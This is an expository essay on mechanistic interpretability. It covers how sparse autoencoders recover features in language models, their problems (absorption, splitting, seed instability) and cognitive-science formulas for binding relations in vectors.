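# Whether mechanistic interpretability can move from recovering features to explaining how models combine them

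## What features are, and what a list of them leaves out

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the activations and weights inside neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), engineers design the training process for such a model, but they do not write the procedure that the trained model carries out, and in almost all cases they do not understand it.

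Since 2023 researchers have been able to break a model's internal states into features, which are pieces a person can recognise and label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", "verb ending in -ing" or "bug in computer code". They can now extract millions of features. It is much less clear whether the same tools, or later ones, can show how features relate to one another and how a model computes some from others.

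### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer holds a long vector of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token alone, and each layer of the network then adds two updates to it. The attention module moves information between positions: it computes how relevant the other tokens are to this one and adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

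$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. Because every module adds its output to a running total, the stream at any depth equals the original token encoding plus everything the modules have contributed so far. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

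The neuron, one entry in the wide middle part of an MLP, is a poor unit for describing all this because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

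### Features as directions

The main alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, usually spread over many neurons. An activation vector $x$ is then a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 representing one feature, and the number $a_i$ is that feature's current strength. Sharkey and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims, that adding feature vectors represents a combination of concepts and that the length of a feature's vector represents the concept's intensity. The inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives the strength of feature $i$ exactly if the feature directions are perpendicular to one another, and approximately if they are nearly perpendicular.

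Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all concepts have linear representations, from a weak version, in which only some do. They cite a good deal of support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers have meant by "feature": a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some behaviour). For work on large catalogues of features, the most useful definition is a direction, or a small subspace, that represents one recognisable property of the input or output.

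A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these almost perpendicular directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, since each active feature registers faintly along the directions of others. This interference stays tolerable if only a few features are active at once.

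Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, though it need not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues add that feature-finding methods can return interpretable results even where there is no superposition, so their success does not establish the superposition hypothesis.

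### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If activations are sums of a few feature vectors from a large set, then the task is to recover that set from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defines the aim as learning a dictionary of feature vectors that includes a close match for every feature the network uses. This presupposes that such features exist, but Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

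Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the SAE in the following form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature vectors, the columns of its weight matrix:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

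Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that without this penalty the SAE could simply copy the activation, because it has more than enough capacity. The factor $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, stops the SAE from lowering its penalty by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long, which would leave the output unchanged.

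In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary holds three features, each of length 1: *duck* at (1, 0), *capybara* at (0, 1) and *river* at (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, all the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activation (−3, −4), the inner products are −3 for *duck*, −4 for *capybara* and 5 for *river*. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only *river* is active, at strength 5. The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is exactly (−3, −4), so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

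If *duck* and *river* are both present at strength 5, their sum is (2, −4). The encoder gives each a strength of 2, because the two directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is (0.8, −1.6), the squared error is 7.2 and the total loss is 7.6. Training would adjust the weights, but it cannot make three directions in a plane mutually perpendicular. The method therefore depends on interfering features rarely occurring together.

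Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

An SAE produces a set of numbered vectors. To label one, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) examines an example from the small model of Bricken and colleagues: the token "growing" in the early sentence of *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator finds himself "growing grim". Four features are noticeably active. One responds to forms of the word "grow" (at 45% of its maximum), one to words that tend to precede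 "me" or "myself" (15%), one to words ending in "-ing" (12%) and one to verbs that involve the human body (8%). Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually simple. Most tokens activate more features, some of them hard to interpret.

### Checking what a feature does

An SAE that reconstructs activations well may still have features that mean nothing. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild a large vocabulary from them without learning anything about what the words mean. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the SAE's loss, and they have two general methods for getting it.

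In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict a property from the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. In an intervention, the researcher removes, replaces or amplifies part of the model's internal state and measures the effect. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which accompanied the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. When they amplified a feature that is active on scam emails, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Such results are good evidence that a feature has a causal role, but each involves a single feature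 amplified, as Grindrod notes, beyond the strength it would usually reach.

### Words and sentences

Anthropic's post explains features by analogy with language. Neurons combine into features and features into internal states, much as letters combine into words and words into sentences. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares learned features to the vocabulary of an internal language, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* proposes that an SAE translates a model's hidden states into short lists of symbols.

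The analogy between features and words, if taken seriously, also shows what a list of features leaves out. Someone who knows that a sentence contains the words "dog", "man" and "bites" does not yet know who bit whom. For that they need a grammar, a general account of how words combine that lets them derive the meaning of sentences they have never seen. Recovering and labelling features produces the equivalent of a word list. A compositional analysis would let someone derive the content of a whole internal state, or the model's behaviour, from the features and how they combine.

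The way features combine can mean two things. One is the structure of what the model represents, such as which property belongs to which object and who did what to whom. The other is the structure of the computation, meaning which features produce which others and by what operation. Progress on one would not automatically bring progress on the other. A researcher might learn exactly how an activation encodes that the dog did the biting without knowing how the model computed it, or might trace how one feature influences the next without knowing how any of them encodes a relation.

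Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give a simple test case for structure in what a model represents, comparing a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck. If a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors of what is in it, both scenes get the same vector. With the toy dictionary above, each is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the SAE returns *duck* at 1 and *capybara* at 1 both times. An extra feature for "perched on" would not help, since it would add the same vector to both. Addition ignores order, so even a perfect SAE would have this problem. Sharkey and colleagues similarly object that the method suits "a bag of features" without internal structure.

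Language models may still distinguish the two scenes. A network could have a separate vector for "duck on top", and a transformer has a vector for every token position, so it need not represent a whole scene as a single sum. Wattenberg and Viégas survey a range of such schemes. But in all of them, the information about what is on top lies in a relation between vectors or positions, which a list of labels does not show. Even a feature labeled "duck on top" appears in the list as one more entry, with no indication that it is related to *duck*.

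A list of features can also miss the structure of the computation entirely. Suppose that features A and B each have strength 0 or 1 and that a later feature C depends on them. In one network, C equals ReLU(A + B − 1), so it requires both. In another, C equals (A + B)/2, so each contributes half. When A and B are both active, C equals 1 in both networks, and the lists of active features are identical. Removing B distinguishes the networks, because C drops to 0 in the first and to 0.5 in the second. Anthropic acknowledges the general point in its post: "even though we have the features, we still need to find the circuits". Sharkey and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that SAEs decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves, which the weights and nonlinearities implement.

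### Where the analogy fails

The comparison with sentences helps pose the question, but it would be a mistake to expect the answer to look like English grammar. Unlike the words in a sentence, the features active on a token have no order, and there are dozens or hundreds of them at every position and layer. A 20-token prompt in a 50-layer model produces 1,000 residual-stream vectors, even counting only one per token at each layer, and each vector has its own list of active features. The lists are not divided into units that correspond to sentences.

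Features also come in degrees, whereas a word is either in a sentence or not. The *royal* component of "king" could be at half strength, and Grindrod asks what that would mean. Several features concern grammar, like the "-ing" feature on "growing", or whole stretches of text, so the boundary between vocabulary and syntax is not where a linguist would draw it.

The most serious mismatch is that a computation, unlike a sentence, is a process rather than a string. A grammar specifies which strings are well formed and what structure they have, but a language model has no counterpart to an ill-formed string, because every input produces activations and an output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* even holds that features get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in, from the input text to the output probabilities. If so, we cannot finish the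 dictionary before starting on the grammar, because the correct label for a feature depends partly on what the model later does with it.

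## Whether recovered features behave like words

English speakers can understand new sentences partly because they already know the words. "Dog" is the same word in every dictionary, and a bigger dictionary does not split it into smaller units. People use it when they speak, and it contributes much the same meaning to "the dog slept" as to "the man bit the dog". Features would need similar properties before anyone could write a grammar for them. A second SAE trained on the same activations should recover the same features, and a larger one should add new features without changing the existing ones. The model should use each feature in its computation. Each feature should also represent the same property wherever it occurs, so that a rule learned from one set of texts applies to others.

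SAEs do not guarantee any of this. Researchers often call an entry in an SAE's dictionary a "latent", which leaves open whether the entry matches a feature of the model.

### Larger dictionaries

In a larger SAE, a single latent is often replaced by several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math", which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, since both latents are easy to recognise and a rule about the letter L can mention both.

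Absorption is a more serious problem. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, a word that is "short" must also start with S. Suppose the S feature is the direction (1, 0) and the "short" feature is (0, 1), each at strength 1. An ordinary S-word then has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs both perfectly, but "short" activates two latents, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ.

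If the S latent's encoder vector is instead (1, −1) and the *short* latent's decoder vector is (1, 1), ordinary S-words still activate only the S latent. On "short", the S latent's inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, the *short* latent has strength 1, and the decoder returns (1, 1). The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to √2 λ, about 1.4λ, so training favours an S latent that doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues observed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned this pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two.

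They then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B by having the model name the first letters of words. Latent 6510 in one SAE appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The model could spell "short", but latent 6510 stayed at zero on that word, and latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. The S component of latent 1085's decoder vector is only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction. Removing latent 1085 sharply lowered the model's preference for the correct letter. Once they had taken out its S component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

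Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and varying the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A rule such as "if the word starts with S, answer S" would therefore need an exception for "short" and every other absorbed word. These exceptions come from the SAE rather than the model, and a researcher who checked only the texts that most activate latent 6510 would miss them.

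Sparsity also favours latents for whole combinations. In an example from Grindrod, a small SAE has five latents, for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have six latents, one for each coloured shape, and use only one. This may be the worst defect for a compositional analysis, because something the model built from *blue* and *square* is then listed as a single unanalysed word.

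*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical kind of dictionary, uses cosine similarity (the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1) to estimate how common such combinations are. It finds each latent's highest similarity to any other latent, then averages these values. If the directions for *blue*, *square* and *circle* are equally long and perpendicular to one another, their similarity is 0, but *blue square* and *blue circle* have a similarity of 0.5. The measure is indirect because latents can be similar for other reasons.

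*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether SAEs yield a unique and complete list of features that have no parts. One experiment inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace existing latents that behaved similarly, but others improved the smaller SAE's performance, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Another experiment trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that latents from large SAEs often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Grindrod declines to rely on these results because they concern only two SAEs, though they fit the evidence on absorption. More encouragingly, if the decomposition turns *blue square* back into *blue* plus *square*, it recovers a little of the structure that the larger dictionary had hidden, but only structure that consists of adding vectors.

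### Repeated training

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With about 131,000 latents and activations from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found that the latents depended on the seed in three language models and several types of SAE. The dependence was stronger in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero, than in SAEs with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

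Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and estimated the probability that each latent would have a match in another run, meaning a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. This 75% is not directly comparable with the 30% above, since the dictionaries here were about an eighth the size. The studies also differ in whether each latent can have only one match, but that probably explains little of the gap, because adding this restriction barely changed the matches.

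The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents tended to concern surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

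Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span largely the same subspace, so they are not just noise. Different seeds may yield different axes for the same region of activation space, just as a map with northeast and northwest axes can locate every point that one with north and east axes can. In simulations with known features confined to a low-dimensional region, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features.

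This is a good answer to the suspicion that SAEs produce features at random, but a grammar needs more. The subspace of the unstable latents has an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the whole space, which is much too large for a single unit, and a rule written in the latents of one run would not carry over to another. The stable latents are better candidates. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new SAEs from those most likely to reappear and, after brief further training, got reconstructions almost as good as those of ordinary SAEs. Still, two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can be about 45 degrees apart. Stability doesn't rule out absorption either. An S latent that fails to fire on "short" could reappear in every run, because that gap lowers the training loss each time.

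### Whether the model uses the features

A latent can have a clear label without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights, which cannot predict text. To score a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, they had a separate language model label each latent and then use the label to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones.

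The scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones. They fell to near chance in a control that gave the model fresh random noise for every token, including repeats. Heap and colleagues speculate that language is already sparse, in that any given word is rare, and that random layers largely preserve this sparsity. If so, an SAE could find latents for particular words even in an untrained network.

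The two kinds of SAE also differed in the variety of tokens their latents responded to. In trained models this variety grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random networks most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. The gap in scores was also wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features.

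The evidence needed depends on the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and separates four questions: whether a sparse autoencoder recovers a known structure, whether a latent's description predicts its activity, whether the model uses the latent in its computation, and whether the latent is useful for some task. A positive answer to one question does not imply a positive answer to another.

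Results on recovery and usefulness are uneven. Researchers can check recovery directly only in synthetic data, where it depends heavily on settings. In one experiment with 128 known features, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them with 20 latents active at a time and 23.4% with 50. On a benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 answers in, a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while one built from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

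Whether the model uses a latent is the question that matters most for a grammar, and interventions are the natural test. But the intervention has to be clean. Replacing an activation $h$ with an edited reconstruction also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change,

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the latents' strengths before and after the edit and $D$ is the matrix of decoder vectors.

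Even a clean edit can mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a counterexample from earlier work. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal between them from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (0, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The diagonal now looks like the direction through which the model uses the concept, although the model never uses that route on ordinary inputs. An edit can also make a feature look irrelevant when the model does use it, because removing the feature may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a successful targeted intervention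 as moderate evidence of a mechanistic role, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence strong.

### Reuse, and what features are parts of

A feature for plural nouns should respond to both "dogs" and "theories". Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature grammatical only if it follows the grammatical contrast when the words change. Absorption is one way a feature can fail such a test.

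Grindrod has doubts about what the features mean. He asks whether they could be parts of word meanings, the way *man* is part of the meaning of "bachelor" in older decompositional theories.

The features active on "growing" are a poor fit because the one for forms of "grow" supplies most of the meaning by itself, leaving little for the other three to add. Grindrod connects this with an old objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means *colour* plus something else, that something else must distinguish red from the other colours. But anything that does this seems to pick out red already, which makes the *colour* part redundant.

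Grindrod also sampled 25 latents at random from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They included latents for references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries and aviation regulations, which do not look like basic building blocks of meaning. Larger SAEs are unlikely to find such building blocks, since one with tens of millions of latents has more entries than a language has words and does not need to build meanings from a small shared set. He concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, listed in a flat dictionary that reveals little about how they are related.

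One hand-picked token and some automatic labels are too little evidence to determine whether more basic parts exist. But even if Grindrod is right that features are like words and not like parts of word meanings, they could still be suitable for a grammar to combine. English grammar combines "red" with "door" without first splitting "red" into *colour* and a remainder. The flatness of the dictionary is a more serious problem, and it would remain even if every latent were stable and correctly labelled.

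### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if better methods removed splitting, absorption and instability, a complete catalogue of features would describe everything a model does only if the strong linear representation hypothesis held and each direction had a meaning that a person could understand in isolation. Together, these two claims form the strong feature hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt both.

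It is unclear which concepts are simple enough to count as single features. *Dog* could be treated as a compound of breeds, or as a simple concept to which each breed adds something. Some internal variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a counter, researchers might never learn what it was for by looking at the texts on which it was most active.

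A system can also act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. A chess program may rank one move above another because it has searched thousands of continuations. It stores the ranking but may not store the reason for it anywhere. Similarly, finding a feature for Arabic text does not show how the model recognises Arabic. The model might only check for Arabic letters, or it might rely on a good deal of grammar.

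One reply is that most uses of SAEs don't require anything so strong. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents some property needs to find only one direction, and the weak linear representation hypothesis is enough for that. Leask allows that SAEs may be useful tools even if they find no canonical units, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary can help researchers discover things they weren't looking for. The counter could have its own direction, so it is an objection to labelling features by the texts that activate them, not to looking for features. Researchers have begun to describe features by their effects on the output instead. The chess program shows that unstored knowledge is possible, but not how much of a language model's competence takes that form.

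These replies justify looking for features. They do not rescue the hope that a catalogue will turn into an explanation merely by getting longer.

### Attempts at better units

Several groups have changed the method. Matryoshka SAEs divide the latents into nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. This tends to make the latents in the smallest group more general, and it reduces both absorption and the merging of features into combinations. Grindrod also looked at a sample of these latents and found that the most general group included one for forms of the verb "to be", but also one for just-in-time compilation in computer code.

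In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) build features out of a model's own neurons. They record the activity of an MLP's neurons on many tokens in a matrix $A$ and approximate it as a product $ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a small group of neurons, and the nonnegative entries of $Y$ give the strength of each group on each token. Because every feature is a group of real neurons, they can check which neurons two features share. The features for the days of the week share a core group, and each day adds neurons of its own. When they apply the method again to the resulting features, the features for *Javascript* and *Python* merge into one for *programming*.

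In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, amplifying these features steered the generated text towards the intended concept better than amplifying SAE features did. The method also relates features to one another, which a standard SAE does not. But these relations are like those in a thesaurus, such as Tuesday being a kind of weekday, and don't explain how a model combines *Tuesday* with anything else.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) try to direct the SAE towards what the model uses. They estimate how much small changes to an activation affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts, and rank directions of change by the size of the effect. For Gemma-2-2B, they keep the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions, which they call the live subspace, and train the SAE on that part of the activation. They also introduce the Matched Filter SAE, which learns a transformation of the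 activations together with the dictionary and uses the same vectors to detect features and to reconstruct the activations.

The new SAE beat the available alternatives on 36 classification tasks when a classifier could use only a few latents, but on a broader set of 113 tasks the gains were marginal. Restricting the SAE to the live subspace helped only in some settings. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues caution that a direction with little effect on average may matter a great deal in a particular context. These benchmarks measure how well a few latents predict a label, and a latent could do that well even if the model does not use it.

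Temporal SAEs aim for features that last longer than a word. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the subject of a text changes slowly while its syntax changes from one token to the next. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a feature for plant biology should be active throughout and a feature for plural nouns only at "plants". They set aside 20% of the latents as high-level and add a term to the loss that includes

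$$-\log \frac{\exp\, s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp\, s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level strengths at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The term is small when neighbouring tokens in the same text have similar high-level strengths and tokens from different texts do not.

On Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using the resulting latents identified a text's subject and the passage a token came from more accurately than classifiers using other SAEs, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Reconstruction was about as good as before. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced four unrelated texts together, different latents became active in each, though some lingered into the next text. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy in Pythia-160m rose by 0.11 on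 identifying the passage and fell by 0.10 on syntax. The units an SAE finds therefore depend partly on what its designers build into the loss.

A latent that stays active for a whole sentence can still behave like a word, because being a word in the relevant sense doesn't depend on how much text a feature covers. The English word "arson" stands for a whole situation, someone deliberately setting fire to property, yet people learn its meaning as a unit. A plant-biology feature that is active throughout a sentence saying that plants convert sunlight into energy would presumably also be active throughout one saying that sunlight converts plants into energy. A more specific feature, active only when plants do the converting, would distinguish the two sentences, but, like "duck on top", it would be another entry in the list. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million sentences consisting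 of a noun, a verb and another noun. A list of sentence features needs an entry for each, whereas a compositional analysis needs 1,100 entries and a rule that tells the subject from the object.

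## How a vector can encode a relation and not just a set

Written English uses word order to distinguish the subject from the object. But a model's residual stream at one position is a single vector, and a sum of feature vectors is the same in any order, so the sum alone doesn't show which feature belongs to the subject. Cognitive scientists debated this problem long before anyone trained a large language model. Their debate produced explicit formulas for storing a relation in a vector, and researchers can now check whether trained networks follow them.

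### The systematicity argument

In the 1980s many cognitive scientists took up connectionism, which explains the mind with networks of simple units that resemble neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), objected that such networks leave a basic fact about thought unexplained. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
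2. The two abilities do not go together by accident, so a theory of the mind must explain why nobody has one without the other.
3. Structured representations would explain it. If a thought has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, and its content depends on those parts and their arrangement, then a mind that can assemble one of the thoughts can assemble the other.
4. Connectionism does not require structured representations. A network could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

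*Connectionist Languages of Thought* illustrates the third premise with "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". *Systematicity redux* presents the conclusion as a dilemma: either connectionism cannot explain systematicity, and so is not an adequate theory of the mind, or it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of neurons, and so is not an alternative to the language of thought.

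That second possibility would be good news for interpretability, because researchers could hope to write a grammar for a network that implements structured representations. It is a problem only for someone who wanted to do without mental symbols.

Language may be less systematic than the first premise suggests. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, point out that "Tyler loves pancakes" is an ordinary sentence but "Pancakes love Tyler" is not. Similarly, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", although "he made her" goes with either word. In their view, a language model learns the whole distribution of such patterns without treating the rule-like ones specially. The pancake example suggests that a formula combining every noun with every position in the same way may capture only part of what a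 model represents. It doesn't refute the premise, since anyone who finds "Pancakes love Tyler" odd has understood it.

Connectionists answered the challenge with new models. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of them and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. The list includes a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky on tensor product representations, which he had introduced at a conference in 1987.

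### Two formulas for binding

A simpler method than Smolensky's goes by the name of additive matrix binding. To store the ordered pair of vectors $x$ and $y$, choose two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, the same for every pair, and compute

$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ now generally changes the result. The inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$ indicates whether feature $v_i$ is in the first item, and the inner product with $Bv_i$ indicates whether it is in the second. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a large space, all these directions are nearly perpendicular, so the readings are approximately right. There is more interference, however, because there are now twice as many directions.

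Suppose a vocabulary has two digits, with $f_2 = (1, 0)$ and $f_7 = (0, 1)$. Plain addition gives (1, 1) for both "2, 7" and "7, 2". If $A$ leaves the first digit's vector unchanged and $B$ swaps the two entries of the second digit's vector, "2, 7" becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), and "7, 2" becomes (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2). The sums now distinguish the two orders, but "2, 2" and "7, 7" both give (1, 1), so two dimensions are not enough to distinguish all four pairs with these matrices.

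Wattenberg and Viégas note that an attention module does something similar to matrix binding when it multiplies vectors from other positions by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The match is inexact because each attention head's low-rank matrix can carry only part of a vector, and nothing guarantees that the outputs of different matrices will stay separable.

Matrix binding also extends to phrases inside phrases. If $M_1$ marks the left branch of a tree and $M_2$ the right, then the structure in which $a$ and $b$ form a phrase that combines with $c$ has the vector

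$$M_1(M_1a + M_2b) + M_2c = M_1M_1a + M_1M_2b + M_2c$$

Each word carries a product of matrices that records its path through the tree.

Smolensky's method gives each position a vector of its own. An item such as "chef" is a filler, and a position such as "subject" is a role. To bind filler $f$ to role $r$, multiply every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$ and arrange the products in a matrix, $fr^\top$. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

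$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

With the same two digits and the roles $r_1 = (1, 0)$ for first and $r_2 = (0, 1)$ for second, the two sequences have different matrices:

$$T_{2,7} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{7,2} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a matrix by $r_1$ returns its first item. For $T_{2,7}$ that is (1, 0), the vector for 2, and for $T_{7,2}$ it is (0, 1), the vector for 7. Smolensky called this step unbinding.

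Unbinding with the role vector itself works here because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If $r_2$ were (1, 1) instead, the matrix for "2, 7" would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by $r_1$ would return (1, 1), a mixture of both digits. Recovering the first digit would then require a separate unbinding vector $u_1$ whose inner product is 1 with $r_1$ and 0 with $r_2$. In this example, $u_1 = (1, -1)$, and multiplying the matrix by it returns (1, 0), the vector for 2. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

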